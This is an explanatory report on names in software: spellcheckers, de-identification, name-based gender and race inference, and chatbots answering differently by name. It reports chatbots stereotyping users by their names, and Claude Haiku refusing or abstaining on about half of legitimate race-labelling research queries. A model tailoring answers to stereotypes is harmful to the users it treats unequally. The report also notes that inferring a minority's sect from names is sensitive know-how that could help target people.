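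Microsoft has accepted much of the criticism. Jayaraman (2024), one of its product managers, says in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action*, a post dated 14 November, that marking a name as a mistake can be "profoundly invalidating" and has an "othering" effect. The company had compared its dictionary with a list of Asian names from another campaign, Elimin8Hate, and found that the dictionary already contained three in four of them. It added the rest, but said that no dictionary can capture every name.

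The British update came about a year later, in December 2025, according to the campaign's entry for the Purpose Awards. Besides adding hundreds of names and getting better at detecting likely ones, Microsoft made its programs behave more consistently, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*. When the campaign repeated its test on the newest birth data, the dictionary rejected just 2% of names.

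On a list the size of the 2023 one, a fall from 43% to 2% would mean about 4,900 fewer rejections. Hundreds of new entries cannot account for that, so most of the fall is probably due to the detection of likely names, and perhaps some of it to greater consistency between devices. This is encouraging, because a program that recognises the general form of a name can accept one that is not in its dictionary. It may still work less well for names that look unlike those its designers had in mind, and the campaign's retest covers only names that British parents give their babies.

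### Finding names in text

Named entity recognition software marks the words in a text that refer to people, places or organisations. Hospitals use it to de-identify patients' notes, removing names and other identifying details so that researchers can study the notes.

Programs that recognise names learn from examples, so they work best when names resemble those in the examples and are used in the same way. "Dr Jane Smith" has a title, a familiar given name and a familiar surname. In "Wulan reported a headache", the name is a single unfamiliar word, and its capital letter doesn't help because any first word would have one. The name in "Cloud reported a headache" is even harder to recognise, because "cloud" is usually not a name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes names as a systematic source of ambiguity for such programs, and cites earlier evidence of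 demographic bias in many tools that recognise names without a large language model. Tokenizers also treat names unequally, which *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) identifies as a source of variation in tests that use names.

If the program misses Wulan's name, the hospital may send researchers a supposedly anonymous note that identifies her. She would then lose her privacy because the program relies on too narrow a definition of a name.

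The most direct comparison of groups is *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), which ran nine de-identification methods on 100 clinical note templates filled with names from 16 sets. The sets varied by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. The same notes appeared with different names, so differences in the notes could not explain the results. Most methods had statistically significant performance gaps on at least three of these four dimensions, and names that are also ordinary words affected performance. Further training on clinical text and diverse names reduced the gaps.

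Name structure is not one of the experiment's four dimensions, so the experiment does not show how the methods would handle a patient with only one name or with a patronymic. The programs it used are also several years old.

More recent evaluations report very high averages. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, a 2025 study of emergency department records, found that the best model had a recall of 99.15% for names, counted by note. Recall is the proportion of relevant items that a program finds. Only 4 of the 3,000 test notes still contained a name, and one of those contained the patient's name.

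Average recall can be this high even when the program does much worse for some groups of names. Suppose 5% of the relevant notes concern patients with names that are unusual in the training data. A recall of 99.15% could mean that the program fails equally rarely for everybody, or that it never fails for the other 95% but misses 17% of the unusual names, since 17% of 5% is 0.85%. Four failures are too few to tell these possibilities apart, so a hospital that wanted to know would have to run a test like the 2023 one, with many names from each group.

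Average scores also depend on the type of record. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested four specialised programs and five general language models on 3,650 records and found performance approaching that of clinicians. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, an early 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 0.949 on general histopathology reports and 0.672 on X-ray reports of bones and muscles. A hospital can't assume that a result from one department, or one population of patients, applies to another.

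Software does not always handle Western names best. *Camellia* (2025) found that language models extracting "entities", a category wider than personal names, from passages in Asian languages were generally more accurate with Asian entities than Western ones, although Llama and Qwen did better with Western ones in Vietnamese and Urdu. The gap also depended a good deal on the language of the passage. For Japanese culture, Qwen's accuracy on the two sets differed by about 19 percentage points in Japanese passages and by less than 5 in English ones.

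### Translation and transliteration

A translation program must identify a word as a name to leave it untranslated, and by default it treats a word that has a meaning as an ordinary word. *Sóley* is also the Icelandic word for a buttercup, and *wulan* is Javanese for "moon". If the hospital runs the women's old medical records through a translator, the English version may call a patient Buttercup or Moon.

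Copying the name unchanged isn't always right either. Icelandic names change their endings with grammatical case, as other nouns do, so a letter addressed "til Sóleyjar Guðmundsdóttur" is for Sóley Guðmundsdóttir. A program that detected the name but did not account for its case endings would copy "Sóleyjar Guðmundsdóttur" into the English text, and the hospital might then record her as two people.

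Transliteration rewrites a name in another script according to its sound. A Japanese clinic might write Wulan as ウラン, because Japanese has no separate l. Converting it back into Latin letters gives "Uran", and a translation program might turn it into "uranium", because ウラン is also the Japanese word for the metal. Sóley might come back as "Sorei". McKenzie lists as false the belief that an algorithm can transform names and reverse the process without loss, except when the algorithm returns its input unchanged.

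Transliteration can add information as well as lose it. Chinese characters have meanings, so a translator can write a foreign name in characters that suggest a woman or a man. Gautam and colleagues report that some researchers consider it important for translation and transliteration to preserve a name's dominant gender association, and that one such paper refers to "names with obvious gender". But Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. A program that chooses characters for Andrea has to guess, and may give Chinese readers a hint of gender that the original name did not contain.

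### Selective dictionaries and standard fields

The makers of spellcheckers have a strong reason to leave some words out. Most people who type "calender", a machine that smooths paper, mean "calendar". Calcagno told The Irish Times that Microsoft kept underlining the rare word because accepting it would hide a common mistake. Similarly, a dictionary that accepted every name in the world would miss many mistakes, because almost any short string of letters is somebody's name.

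This defence supports some selection, but the rate didn't have to be as high as 41%, since Microsoft's own update cut it to 2%. However, the campaign's retest counted only names, so it didn't measure how many typing errors the new version misses.

A reader of Language Log suggested that spellcheckers should stop automatically correcting capitalised words in the middle of a sentence. That would protect names such as Dhruti and Wulan in most sentences, but Fontenelle replied that many users want help with names too, such as when they type "Benjanin" for "Benjamin". Another reader pointed out that the rule would fail in German, which capitalises all nouns. A reasonable compromise is to underline an unfamiliar capitalised word without replacing it. Another commenter, Theo Vosse, described a method he had published in 1991, in which the program first counts how often each word appears in the document.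 An unfamiliar word spelled the same way ten times is more likely to be a name than a repeated typo.

Users can also add names to a personal dictionary, but this is a modest remedy. It leaves the work to the person whose name the software gets wrong, and it does not affect other people's devices. The University of Portsmouth's *Managing autocorrect and spellcheck in Microsoft 365* also warns that changes in one Microsoft program do not always apply in another, so the remedy may not even cover all of the user's own software.

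Standard name fields are useful because institutions need to find people again. Separate fields let a clerk search by surname and a program reject obvious mistakes. *LWers try to figure things out from relatively simple principles*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that although a name can contain a number, most numbers in name fields are probably errors. Depending on what a database is for, preventing those errors may be worth excluding a few people.

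Forms can catch errors without excluding people. W3C suggests that designers who want to discourage initials show a warning instead of blocking the user, since some people's names are one letter long. A form could also display "Is this correct?" when a name contains a digit or the surname box is empty, and then accept the user's answer.

Compulsory surname fields can also make records harder to search and match. If fifty patients with single names type a full stop as their surname, a search for that surname returns all fifty. If Wulan types a full stop at one hospital and repeats her name at another, a program that compares surnames will not match her records.

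W3C's main recommendation is to ask whether separate fields are necessary and, where possible, to use a single box for the full name. Sóley and Wulan could both fill it in correctly. An optional question about how patients would like the hospital to address them would also help those from Thailand, where people generally go by a nickname. Glyph proposes in *What's In A Name* that users enter the parts of their name separately and label each part themselves. This records more about the name, but it takes more work for the user, and other systems may not be able to interpret the labels.

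Using a single field for the full name does not make lists easy to sort. W3C notes that one María José Carreño Quiñones may expect to be listed under C, while another, from a different part of the Spanish-speaking world, may expect to be listed under Q. Even if a hospital stops requiring surnames, airlines, insurers and government offices may still demand them. In many places, states originally imposed surnames.

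The hospital can, however, keep the name exactly as the patient gave it and make altered copies for particular purposes. A search index can contain "Soley" as well as "Sóley", so that a clerk with an English keyboard can find her. If an insurer's system requires a surname, the hospital's software can add a placeholder to the copy it sends and leave Wulan's own record unchanged. This takes more storage and some extra programming, but it avoids overwriting the original, which caused much of the harm in the earlier steps.

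## Inferring gender and race from names

A hospital can store a patient's name correctly and still infer the wrong gender or race from it. Researchers, companies and auditors make such inferences when they have a list of names but no record of gender or race.

### How a name becomes a label

The classifier that counted Miaoran Li as a woman relied on how often his name belongs to each sex in a reference list. Classifiers for race can work in the same way. For a name $n$ and a category $c$, this conditional frequency is

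$$P(c \mid n) = \frac{\text{people on the list with name } n \text{ in category } c}{\text{people on the list with name } n}$$

The classifier then applies a cut-off, often 50%, to turn the frequency into a label. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of a list on which 77% of people called Leslie are women. The classifier labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. No method that uses only the name can do better, because it can't distinguish one Leslie from another.

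The error rate depends on the list of names used. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2023) combines 36 sources from over 150 countries, and on its data, guessing the more common gender for the name Leslie would be wrong 42% of the time. The people on the list may also differ from the people under study. Lockhart and colleagues point out that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. A classifier based on US baby names would probably undercount women among the gender scholars and overcount them among the mathematical sociologists.

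Researchers still use simple versions of this method. *Science under Threat?* (2026), an economics paper, uses a language model to rate authors' first names on a scale from "male" to "female". It merges "mostly female" with "female", does the same for the male ratings, and treats "impossible to know" as missing. For ethnicity, it assigns each surname its most likely category in a US census file. This rule classifies every author called Lee as Asian, although only about 44% of Americans called Lee are Asian, according to the census figures used in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022).

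### Combining surname and place of residence

Black and white Americans often share surnames, so researchers add information about where people live. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For race $r$, surname $s$ and place $g$, the formula is

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the proportion of people with the surname who belong to race $r$, and $P(g \mid r)$ is the proportion of people of that race who live in the place. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing $P(g \mid r)$ with the race's share of the local population divided by its share of the national population gives the same answer and is easier to do by hand.

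Take someone called Lee who lives in an invented neighbourhood where 60% of residents are Black. The other figures come from Kozlowski and colleagues.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Lee | 43.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Share of US population | 5.0% | 12.4% | 16.5% | 66.1% |
| Share of neighbourhood | 2% | 60% | 8% | 30% |
| BISG probability | 15% | 70% | 1% | 14% |

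For "Black", the calculation is 0.169 × 0.60 / 0.124, or about 0.818. The results for all four categories add up to 1.172, and 0.818 is 70% of that. The surname alone makes "Asian" the most likely category for this person, but adding the address makes "Black" by far the most likely.

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false. The category "Asian" includes people called Patel and people called Nguyen, who may well live in different towns. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) cites research that found this biases results for minority subpopulations. It also cites research that found BISG is most likely to mistake members of racial minorities for white people if they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods. An audit of lending could therefore leave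 many better-off Black borrowers out of its figures for Black people.

### One thousand people with the same name

Suppose a researcher wants to count the women among 10,000 authors. The classifier scores 1,000 of the names as 60% female, and the score is right, so 600 of these authors are women and 400 are men. The other 9,000 have unambiguous names, and 2,700 of them are women, so the true proportion of women is 33%. The researcher could label all 1,000 as female, exclude them, or count each one as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man.

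| Method | People mislabelled | Estimate for the 1,000 | Estimate for all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all as female | 400 | 100% women | 37% women |
| Exclude | 0 | None | 30% women |
| Weight by probability | 0, since nobody gets a label | 60% women | 33% women |

Gautam and colleagues say that labelling everyone causes systematic error, while excluding some people causes selection bias. In this example, exclusion lowers the estimate because women are more common among those excluded. Van Buskirk and colleagues found a similar effect in a dataset of language researchers that was 72.7% male. In that dataset, 85% of the men but only 78% of the women had strongly gendered names that were common in the reference data. Counting only people with those names gave an estimate of 74.5% male.

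When they instead labelled everyone they could, the estimate was 73.2%, which is closer to the truth. Many individual labels can be wrong without distorting the total, as long as about as many women are labelled "male" as men are labelled "female".

Weighting gives the right total here only because the score matches the share of women among these authors. In a field where only 400 of the 1,000 were women, weighting would still count 600. If the reference list has only two gender categories, all three methods erase non-binary authors by never counting anyone as non-binary.

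Weighting also fails if the researcher wants to compare the groups. Suppose the 600 women have 10 citations each and the 400 men have 20. Every author counts toward the women's average with a weight of 0.6 and toward the men's with a weight of 0.4. Both averages therefore equal 14, the average for all 1,000 people, and the real gap of 10 citations disappears. With a mix of names, some more informative than others, the gap would shrink instead of disappearing.

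### How often the labels are wrong

Researchers have to ask people how they identify to measure how often these tools are wrong. Lockhart and colleagues surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared 19,924 responses with the output of four gender tools and four race tools. The two best gender tools misclassified 4.4% and 4.6% of people, and the race tools misclassified between 14% and 53%. Gautam and colleagues cite the study for overall error rates of 4.6% to 86%, but the 86% is the accuracy of the best race tool.

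The average error rates hide large differences between groups. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was wrong about every non-binary person and about 57% of transgender people. Most of the transgender people it misgendered (92%) were also non-binary, and its error rate for transgender men was 8%. The comparison included only 97 transgender people, so the rates for them are rough.

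Lockhart and colleagues found that the best tool for inferring race from names misclassified between 55% and 80% of people who described themselves as Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or "Other". For white, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean people, the rate was below 10%. The scoring was generous, since it left out names that got no label and counted partly correct answers as correct. But only 14% of the authors they contacted responded, and they warn that overall rates will differ in other populations.

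More data would not remove most of these differences. The masculine Chinese name 张伟 and the feminine 张薇 both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters. In one dataset that Van Buskirk and colleagues examined, 47% of people whom software had classed as Chinese had names that were weakly gendered or missing from the reference data, compared with 5% of those classed as English.

A tool can improve its average accuracy by treating such people worse. For names missing from their data, Van Buskirk and colleagues found that guessing "male" every time matched up to 77.5% of the labels, because most of the researchers in their datasets were men, though it mislabeled every woman. NamSor, a paid service that offers a label for almost any name, did about as well on the same names. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would not notice if a tool had reached its score by labeling every woman with a rare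 name as a man.

The regional differences persisted in a recent test. For *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026), Sebo, Shamsi and Wang ran three gender tools on the names of 11,999 marathon finishers whose gender was on record. NamSor did best, with an error rate of 4.8% overall, but 12.8% for Asian runners and 0.4% for Europeans. Accepting only answers with at least 90% confidence reduced the error rate among labelled runners to 1.1%, but left about a fifth of runners without a label.

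High cut-offs cause a different problem for race. Kozlowski and colleagues applied cut-offs to the surnames of 1.6 million US authors. A 90% cut-off counts an author called Washington as Black, because 91.6% of people with that surname are Black, but it never counts a Black author called Lee. Many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among white Americans, partly because slaveholders named the people they enslaved. As a result, cut-offs undercounted Black authors and usually overcounted white ones. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend weighting instead, which adds 0.169 to the count of Black authors for every author called Lee.

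They had no self-reports from the authors, so they used the weighted count itself as the benchmark. It may not be accurate either, because US authors differ from the US population. They estimate that Asian people make up 24.5% of authors with known surnames but 5% of the population, so an author called Lee is probably more likely to be Asian than the census figure suggests.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, checked race estimates against self-reports for a sample of 19,998 North Carolina voters, 25% of whom had registered as Black. Assigning each voter the most likely race for their surname produced an estimate of 5.5% Black. Weighting by the same surname probabilities raised the estimate to about 15%, and adding voters' addresses brought it to within three percentage points of the registered share. This supports weighting over assigning each person a single label, but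 it also shows that weighting can be far off when the reference population differs in composition from the sample.

### Language models as classifiers

Language models can use first names, which the usual form of BISG ignores. Dasanaike gave several models the names and counties of voters in Florida and North Carolina and asked for each voter's race. In Florida, Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for BISG. For Black voters, the figures were 81.7% and 48.8%. The samples contained equal numbers of four racial groups, which puts BISG at a disadvantage because it does best on white voters.

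Memorisation of public voter files doesn't seem to explain the models' results. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that accuracy held up for voters who registered after the models' training ended, and for invented names.

Language models can also guess attributes that few governments publish alongside people's names, which makes them useful to anyone who wants to target a minority. In Dasanaike's sample of Lebanese voters, Gemini correctly identified the religious sect of 64.3%. Its accuracy was 97.4% for Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 12.2% for Roman Catholics.

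Pipal and colleagues rate language models less highly. In their sample, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of them. For the rest it refused, answered "Unknown" or gave a category outside the test. Pyethnicity, an older kind of neural network trained on voter files, labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the most confident half of its answers, its accuracy rose to 94.1%, so the language model's apparent lead came from which voters it labelled.

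Haiku left 75% of Black voters without a label, but only 18% of Hispanic voters. The Black voters it marked "Unknown" were older than the average Black voter. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels made the gap look like about 10 years. Most of the excess came from the missing labels, so even perfect labels for the remaining voters would have overstated the gap.

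The wording of the request also affects how many names a model labels and how accurately. In a trial with 200 names, telling Haiku that the labels were for aggregate research raised the proportion it labelled from 50% to 82%, but lowered its accuracy from 80% to 61%. A request for "ethnic or cultural background" produced labels for only 1% of names. Stronger models released since then may refuse more or less often, but they still can't recover information that a name does not contain. Every tool that Pipal and colleagues tried on the most ambiguous of 10,000 Chinese names identified gender correctly for 51% or 52% of people, and always choosing the more common gender would have been right for only 55.5%.

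*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) also infers group membership from names, but replaces census frequencies with lists of names that language models generate for each group. In tests on US voter files, the 1900 US census and the Lebanese voter registry, its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the people given a 60% chance of belonging to a group did belong to it. This could make weighted estimates possible in countries that publish no data on names and ethnicity, though researchers there would have little data to check the estimates against.

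### Identity and perception

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. A name can be a good measure of how people perceive someone even when it is a poor measure of that person's identity. Suppose a researcher shows the name from the earlier example to 100 journal editors, and 95 assume that the author is a woman. Labeling everyone with the name "female" is wrong about the identity of 400 of the 1,000 people who have it, but it matches what editors assume about any of them about 95% of the time. A man with this name may therefore face prejudice against women from editors who have never met him.

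Lockhart and colleagues therefore accept name-based inference in studies of how others classify people, such as research on whether journals treat manuscripts by people with East Asian names differently. The same reasoning supports the résumé experiments, in which employers had little besides a name to suggest an applicant's race.

However, claims about how editors perceive names need separate evidence. A birth register records which babies received a name, but an editor reading that name may assume something different about the author. Editors in Italy and Germany may also assume different genders for a name such as Andrea. Editors who know the author will not rely on the name at all.

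Evaluations of these tools often confuse how people identify with how others classify them. Gautam and colleagues criticize some studies for treating annotators' labels as people's own answers. Two of the three datasets that Van Buskirk and colleagues used to test their classifier consist largely of annotators' labels, based on photographs, personal web pages and similar evidence. Agreement with these labels is evidence that the tool classifies people as others do, but it is less informative about how often the tool's results would differ from people's own answers.

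Names may be most informative about the people who chose them. Gautam and colleagues endorse the sociologist Weitman's advice that "inferences from names must be to the givers of these names", and to groups of givers instead of individuals. For example, researchers have used the names that immigrant parents choose to study attitudes towards assimilation. Such a study can treat a local name as the parents' choice without assuming anything about the child's identity.

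### Audits without recorded identities

Discrimination is hard to detect if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. US mortgage applications include race, but lenders generally may not ask about it when someone applies for a credit card or a car loan. An auditor who has borrowers' names, addresses and interest rates can use BISG to estimate whether Black borrowers pay more as a group, without deciding the race of any one borrower. If the auditor refuses to use names in order to protect Black borrowers, a lender that overcharges them may continue unnoticed.

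Similar arguments apply to publishing and the media. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) agrees that asking people is best but not feasible for large historical bibliographies, many of whose authors are presumably dead. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* also says self-identification has the strongest construct validity for identity, but uses inference because the dataset is too large for a survey. It publishes figures only for whole research communities.

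Estimating a difference between groups takes more care than estimating their sizes. In the North Carolina sample, 20.4% of white voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. Pipal and colleagues found that using labels understated the gap by 36% to 65%, and using weights understated it by 58% to 81%. An auditor who understated a gap in interest rates by as much could miss most of the discrimination.

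A method called BIRDiE, which estimates race and the outcome together, did much better. If Black voters in the data tend to be Democrats, a Democrat called Lee becomes somewhat more likely to be Black, which changes the party estimate for Black voters. The program repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Its main estimates were within three points of the true gap, although some versions that modelled each county separately missed by up to 12. BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, names are unrelated to the outcome. This assumption could fail in a lending audit if, for example, loan officers treated Black applicants with distinctively Black names worse than other Black applicants.

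Auditors may miss small groups whatever method they use. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* notes that BISG is used for Medicare patients. It also cites a study in which US datasets misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. The datasets had assigned race in various ways, including by algorithm.

US regulators have recently become much less interested in this kind of audit. Statistical comparisons are especially useful for finding disparate impact, which the National Consumer Law Center describes as harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation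 B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that another federal banking regulator removed the concept from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

Lenders still have reasons to run such audits. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. The legal change weakens one practical argument for inference in the United States, but it does not affect whether the estimates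 are accurate.

### Which uses are acceptable?

Gautam and colleagues sort uses of names into three grades.

| Judgement | Use |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Studying what language models associate with names, or how people perceive names |
| Marginally acceptable | Testing a model for gender bias with imaginary people whose names stand for a gender |
| Unacceptable | Inferring real people's identities from their names, or reporting results about real people that rest only on such inferences |

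Gautam and colleagues think that tests with imaginary people strengthen the popular belief that names reveal gender, even though such tests misgender no one. They also find it unacceptable to use names without studying the place, period and culture the names come from.

Their guiding questions are meant to expose these problems before a study begins. Researchers should ask whether they are studying names or people, which aspect of people interests them, and whether they need language software at all, since interviews might provide better evidence. They should consider who could be harmed and whether the work gives more power to the people it describes or to those who classify them. They should also separate description from prescription, for example by distinguishing a report that a model associates "Marius" with "he" from a claim that it should. The last question is "Is it still worth it?",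 and Gautam and colleagues emphasise that researchers can answer no.

These questions are easy to answer for the conference organisers, who want to know how many women are speaking. They are already in contact with every speaker and could add an optional question to the registration form. A classifier would save them almost no work and would still misclassify Li.

The lending audit is a harder case. Gautam and colleagues reject "social good" as a reason to sideline the harms, and say that nobody should take name-based results seriously without a corresponding analysis of self-reports. Lockhart and colleagues also recommend refusal in some cases, but they allow estimates for groups if researchers check them against self-reports from the population they are studying. The two positions may be compatible, because an estimate checked this way no longer rests only on names. A lender could check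 its estimates on mortgage customers, whose race is on record. However, 82.6% of the mortgage applicants in the data that Kozlowski and colleagues used were white, compared with 66.1% of the population, so the errors might differ for people with car loans.

Sometimes self-reports make inference from names unnecessary. If a researcher picked 1,000 of the 10,000 authors at random and all of them replied, the estimated proportion of women would usually be within about three percentage points of the truth. The survey could also count non-binary authors. In practice, many people don't reply, and those who do may not be representative. Some also reject the listed categories. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, 5.9% of respondents described their race or ethnicity in their own words instead. Inference is therefore most useful for questions that a modest survey can't answer, such as how the proportion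 of women changed over fifty years in each of several hundred journals.

A tool can also abstain when a name is uninformative. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that developers distinguish names with too little data from names with plenty of data but no clear association. Labelling the second kind "unknown" respects people who chose an ambiguous name on purpose. Abstaining avoids mislabelling individuals, but it can badly distort estimates for a group, as Haiku's results showed. Pipal and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the proportion of each group left unlabelled, which again requires self-reports from at least some of those people.

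## What large language models presume from a name

Unlike a name-based classifier, a chatbot can change its answers based on a name without stating any label. A user who sees one answer can't tell whether another name would have produced a different one, so researchers ask a model the same question many times under different names.

### How a name reaches a chatbot

Users often supply their names during a task, for example by pasting in a résumé or asking for help with an email that ends in their signature. The name stays in the conversation and can affect later answers. ChatGPT can also keep it for future chats, through a memory feature that is on by default or a short profile that users can write about themselves. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that the user's name is the most common single memory, and that ChatGPT had access to a name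 in about 15% of a user's chats at the time. Other chatbots, such as Pi, require a name.

The software passes a stored name to the model as text, such as "User's name is Ashley", along with the question. Every token in the answer depends on all of this text, so the name can affect the answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. The model learns from its training text which words tend to appear together, so nobody needs to program a connection between names and topics.

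### Changing only the name

These experiments have the same design as the résumé experiments on employers, with a prompt in place of the résumé. Because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, its answers can differ even for the same name, so researchers need many answers for each name.

Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who types "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". ECE can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. When the user's stored name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time. When it was Ashley, its suggestions split almost evenly between engineering and education.

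A single pair of answers would prove little. If both names produced each kind of answer half the time, a quarter of all random pairs would still give education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony. Another quarter would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

$$h = P(\text{stereotypical pair}) - P(\text{reversed pair})$$

With the 50–50 split for both names, $h$ is zero. With the actual figures, about 47.5% of pairs would match the stereotype and 2.5% would reverse it, so $h$ would be about 0.45 if raters judged every such pair harmful.

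### Stereotypes in ordinary chats

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real chats to six of the company's models to study "first-person fairness", or fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research concerned people whom an institution judges with a model's help. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* points out that drafting one's own résumé is a different task from screening other people's.

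GPT-4o rated the pairs of answers. The researchers hid which name went with which answer, because GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype when it had that information.

In 100,000 chats with GPT-4o mini, ratings for accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality did not differ significantly by the gender or race associated with the name. Harmful gender stereotypes were rare, at a fraction of 1% on average in each of nine domains, such as education and travel. They were most common when users asked for a story, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5, had the worst results.

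Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, removed most of the problem. On tasks that the researchers chose partly because they showed bias, the finished models produced stereotypes about a fifth as often as earlier versions. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for Melissa, and one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms for Anthony. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

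Smaller differences in style remained. GPT-4o rated the answer to a typically female name as simpler in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about stylistic features like this. They agreed with it closely about gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.86) but much less about stereotypes of Hispanic people (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable.

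The low averages are good news, but they include many requests that leave little room for a stereotype, such as fixing a line of code, so the effects could still be large on a few ambiguous questions like the one about "ece". The experiment also left each user's wording and choice of topic unchanged, and these may reveal more about a person than a name does. Outsiders can repeat the analysis of public chats but not of private ones.

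### Guessing a culture

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also infer a culture from a first name. They took 900 names from a dataset of Facebook users, 30 popular ones from each of 30 countries. Each prompt began "My name is" and the name, then asked for help with food and drink, traditions and rituals, or clothing, with questions such as "What are some dinner options I can try?" and "What color should I wear to a wedding?"

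Four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 32B, Mistral Nemo and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) each produced about 90,000 answers. A larger Llama model then judged whether each answer favoured a particular country, based mainly on its first suggestion. Answers that drew on several cultures were meant to count as unbiased.

Models favour some countries even when they have no name to go on, notably the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. Pawar and colleagues therefore subtracted this default:

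$$\text{Bias}_{\text{adj}} = \text{Bias}_{\text{with name}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{without name}}$$

Adding a name raised the proportion of answers that favoured its country of origin from 0.1% to 5% for clothing, and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The effect varied widely between countries, reaching 20% to 35% for Japan, Korea, India and the United States. For Switzerland, Canada and Sweden it was sometimes negative, so a typical Swedish name could produce fewer Swedish suggestions than no name at all. A smaller test of GPT-4o mini, with 15 names per country, gave similar results.

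The flattening is clearest with names that several countries share. The adjusted figures for Maria were 11.5% for Mexico, 9.1% for the United States and 9.0% for Italy, but only 0.8% for Portugal. A Portuguese woman called Maria would be much more likely to get a Mexican suggestion than a Portuguese one.

Pawar and colleagues also asked the models directly where each name came from. They counted a name as flattened if a model included the right country in a list of possible origins but chose a different one when it had to pick one. This happened to 92.5% of Canadian names and 55% of Brazilian and British ones. Much of this flattening comes from requiring a single answer, so the Canadian figure is less bad than it sounds. Far more Americans than Canadians are called James, so "United States" is the best single guess for that name, just as "female" is the best single guess for Leslie.

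The other results have limits too. The judge agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, which is good but leaves room for error when many of the rates are only a few per cent. Several questions used the word "traditional", which invites an answer about a particular culture, and the word "tradition" produced the most bias when the prompt included a name. Pawar and colleagues treat each country as one culture, which they acknowledge is itself a kind of flattening. They also had no real users, so they could measure how often models acted on a guess but not how often the guess was wrong or unwelcome.

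### Which of these effects are representational

When a chatbot gives Ashley ideas for a nursery school because of her name, it applies a stereotype about women, which is a representational harm by most definitions. If it suggests kimchi to every user with a Korean name, it treats Koreans as if they all ate the same food. This counts as flattening even if no single suggestion is insulting. It is less clear whether the missing Portuguese suggestions amount to erasure, because under Liu and colleagues' definition someone would have to identify the unjust pattern that the omission repeats.

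Giving women simpler explanations could be a quality-of-service harm if they wanted the technical version. It could also be a representational harm, since it suggests that women understand less. If a chatbot advised a woman to ask for a lower salary and she got less as a result, the harm would be allocative.

### Names and tokens

Experiments that swap names assume that the names differ only in what they suggest about a person, but the tokenizer may also divide them differently. "Emily" can be a single token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei's *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (September 2026) examines these differences with a method called NameTrace.

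They ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 in all 12. Common names are more likely to have their own token, so the proportion of *people* with a single-token name must be much higher.

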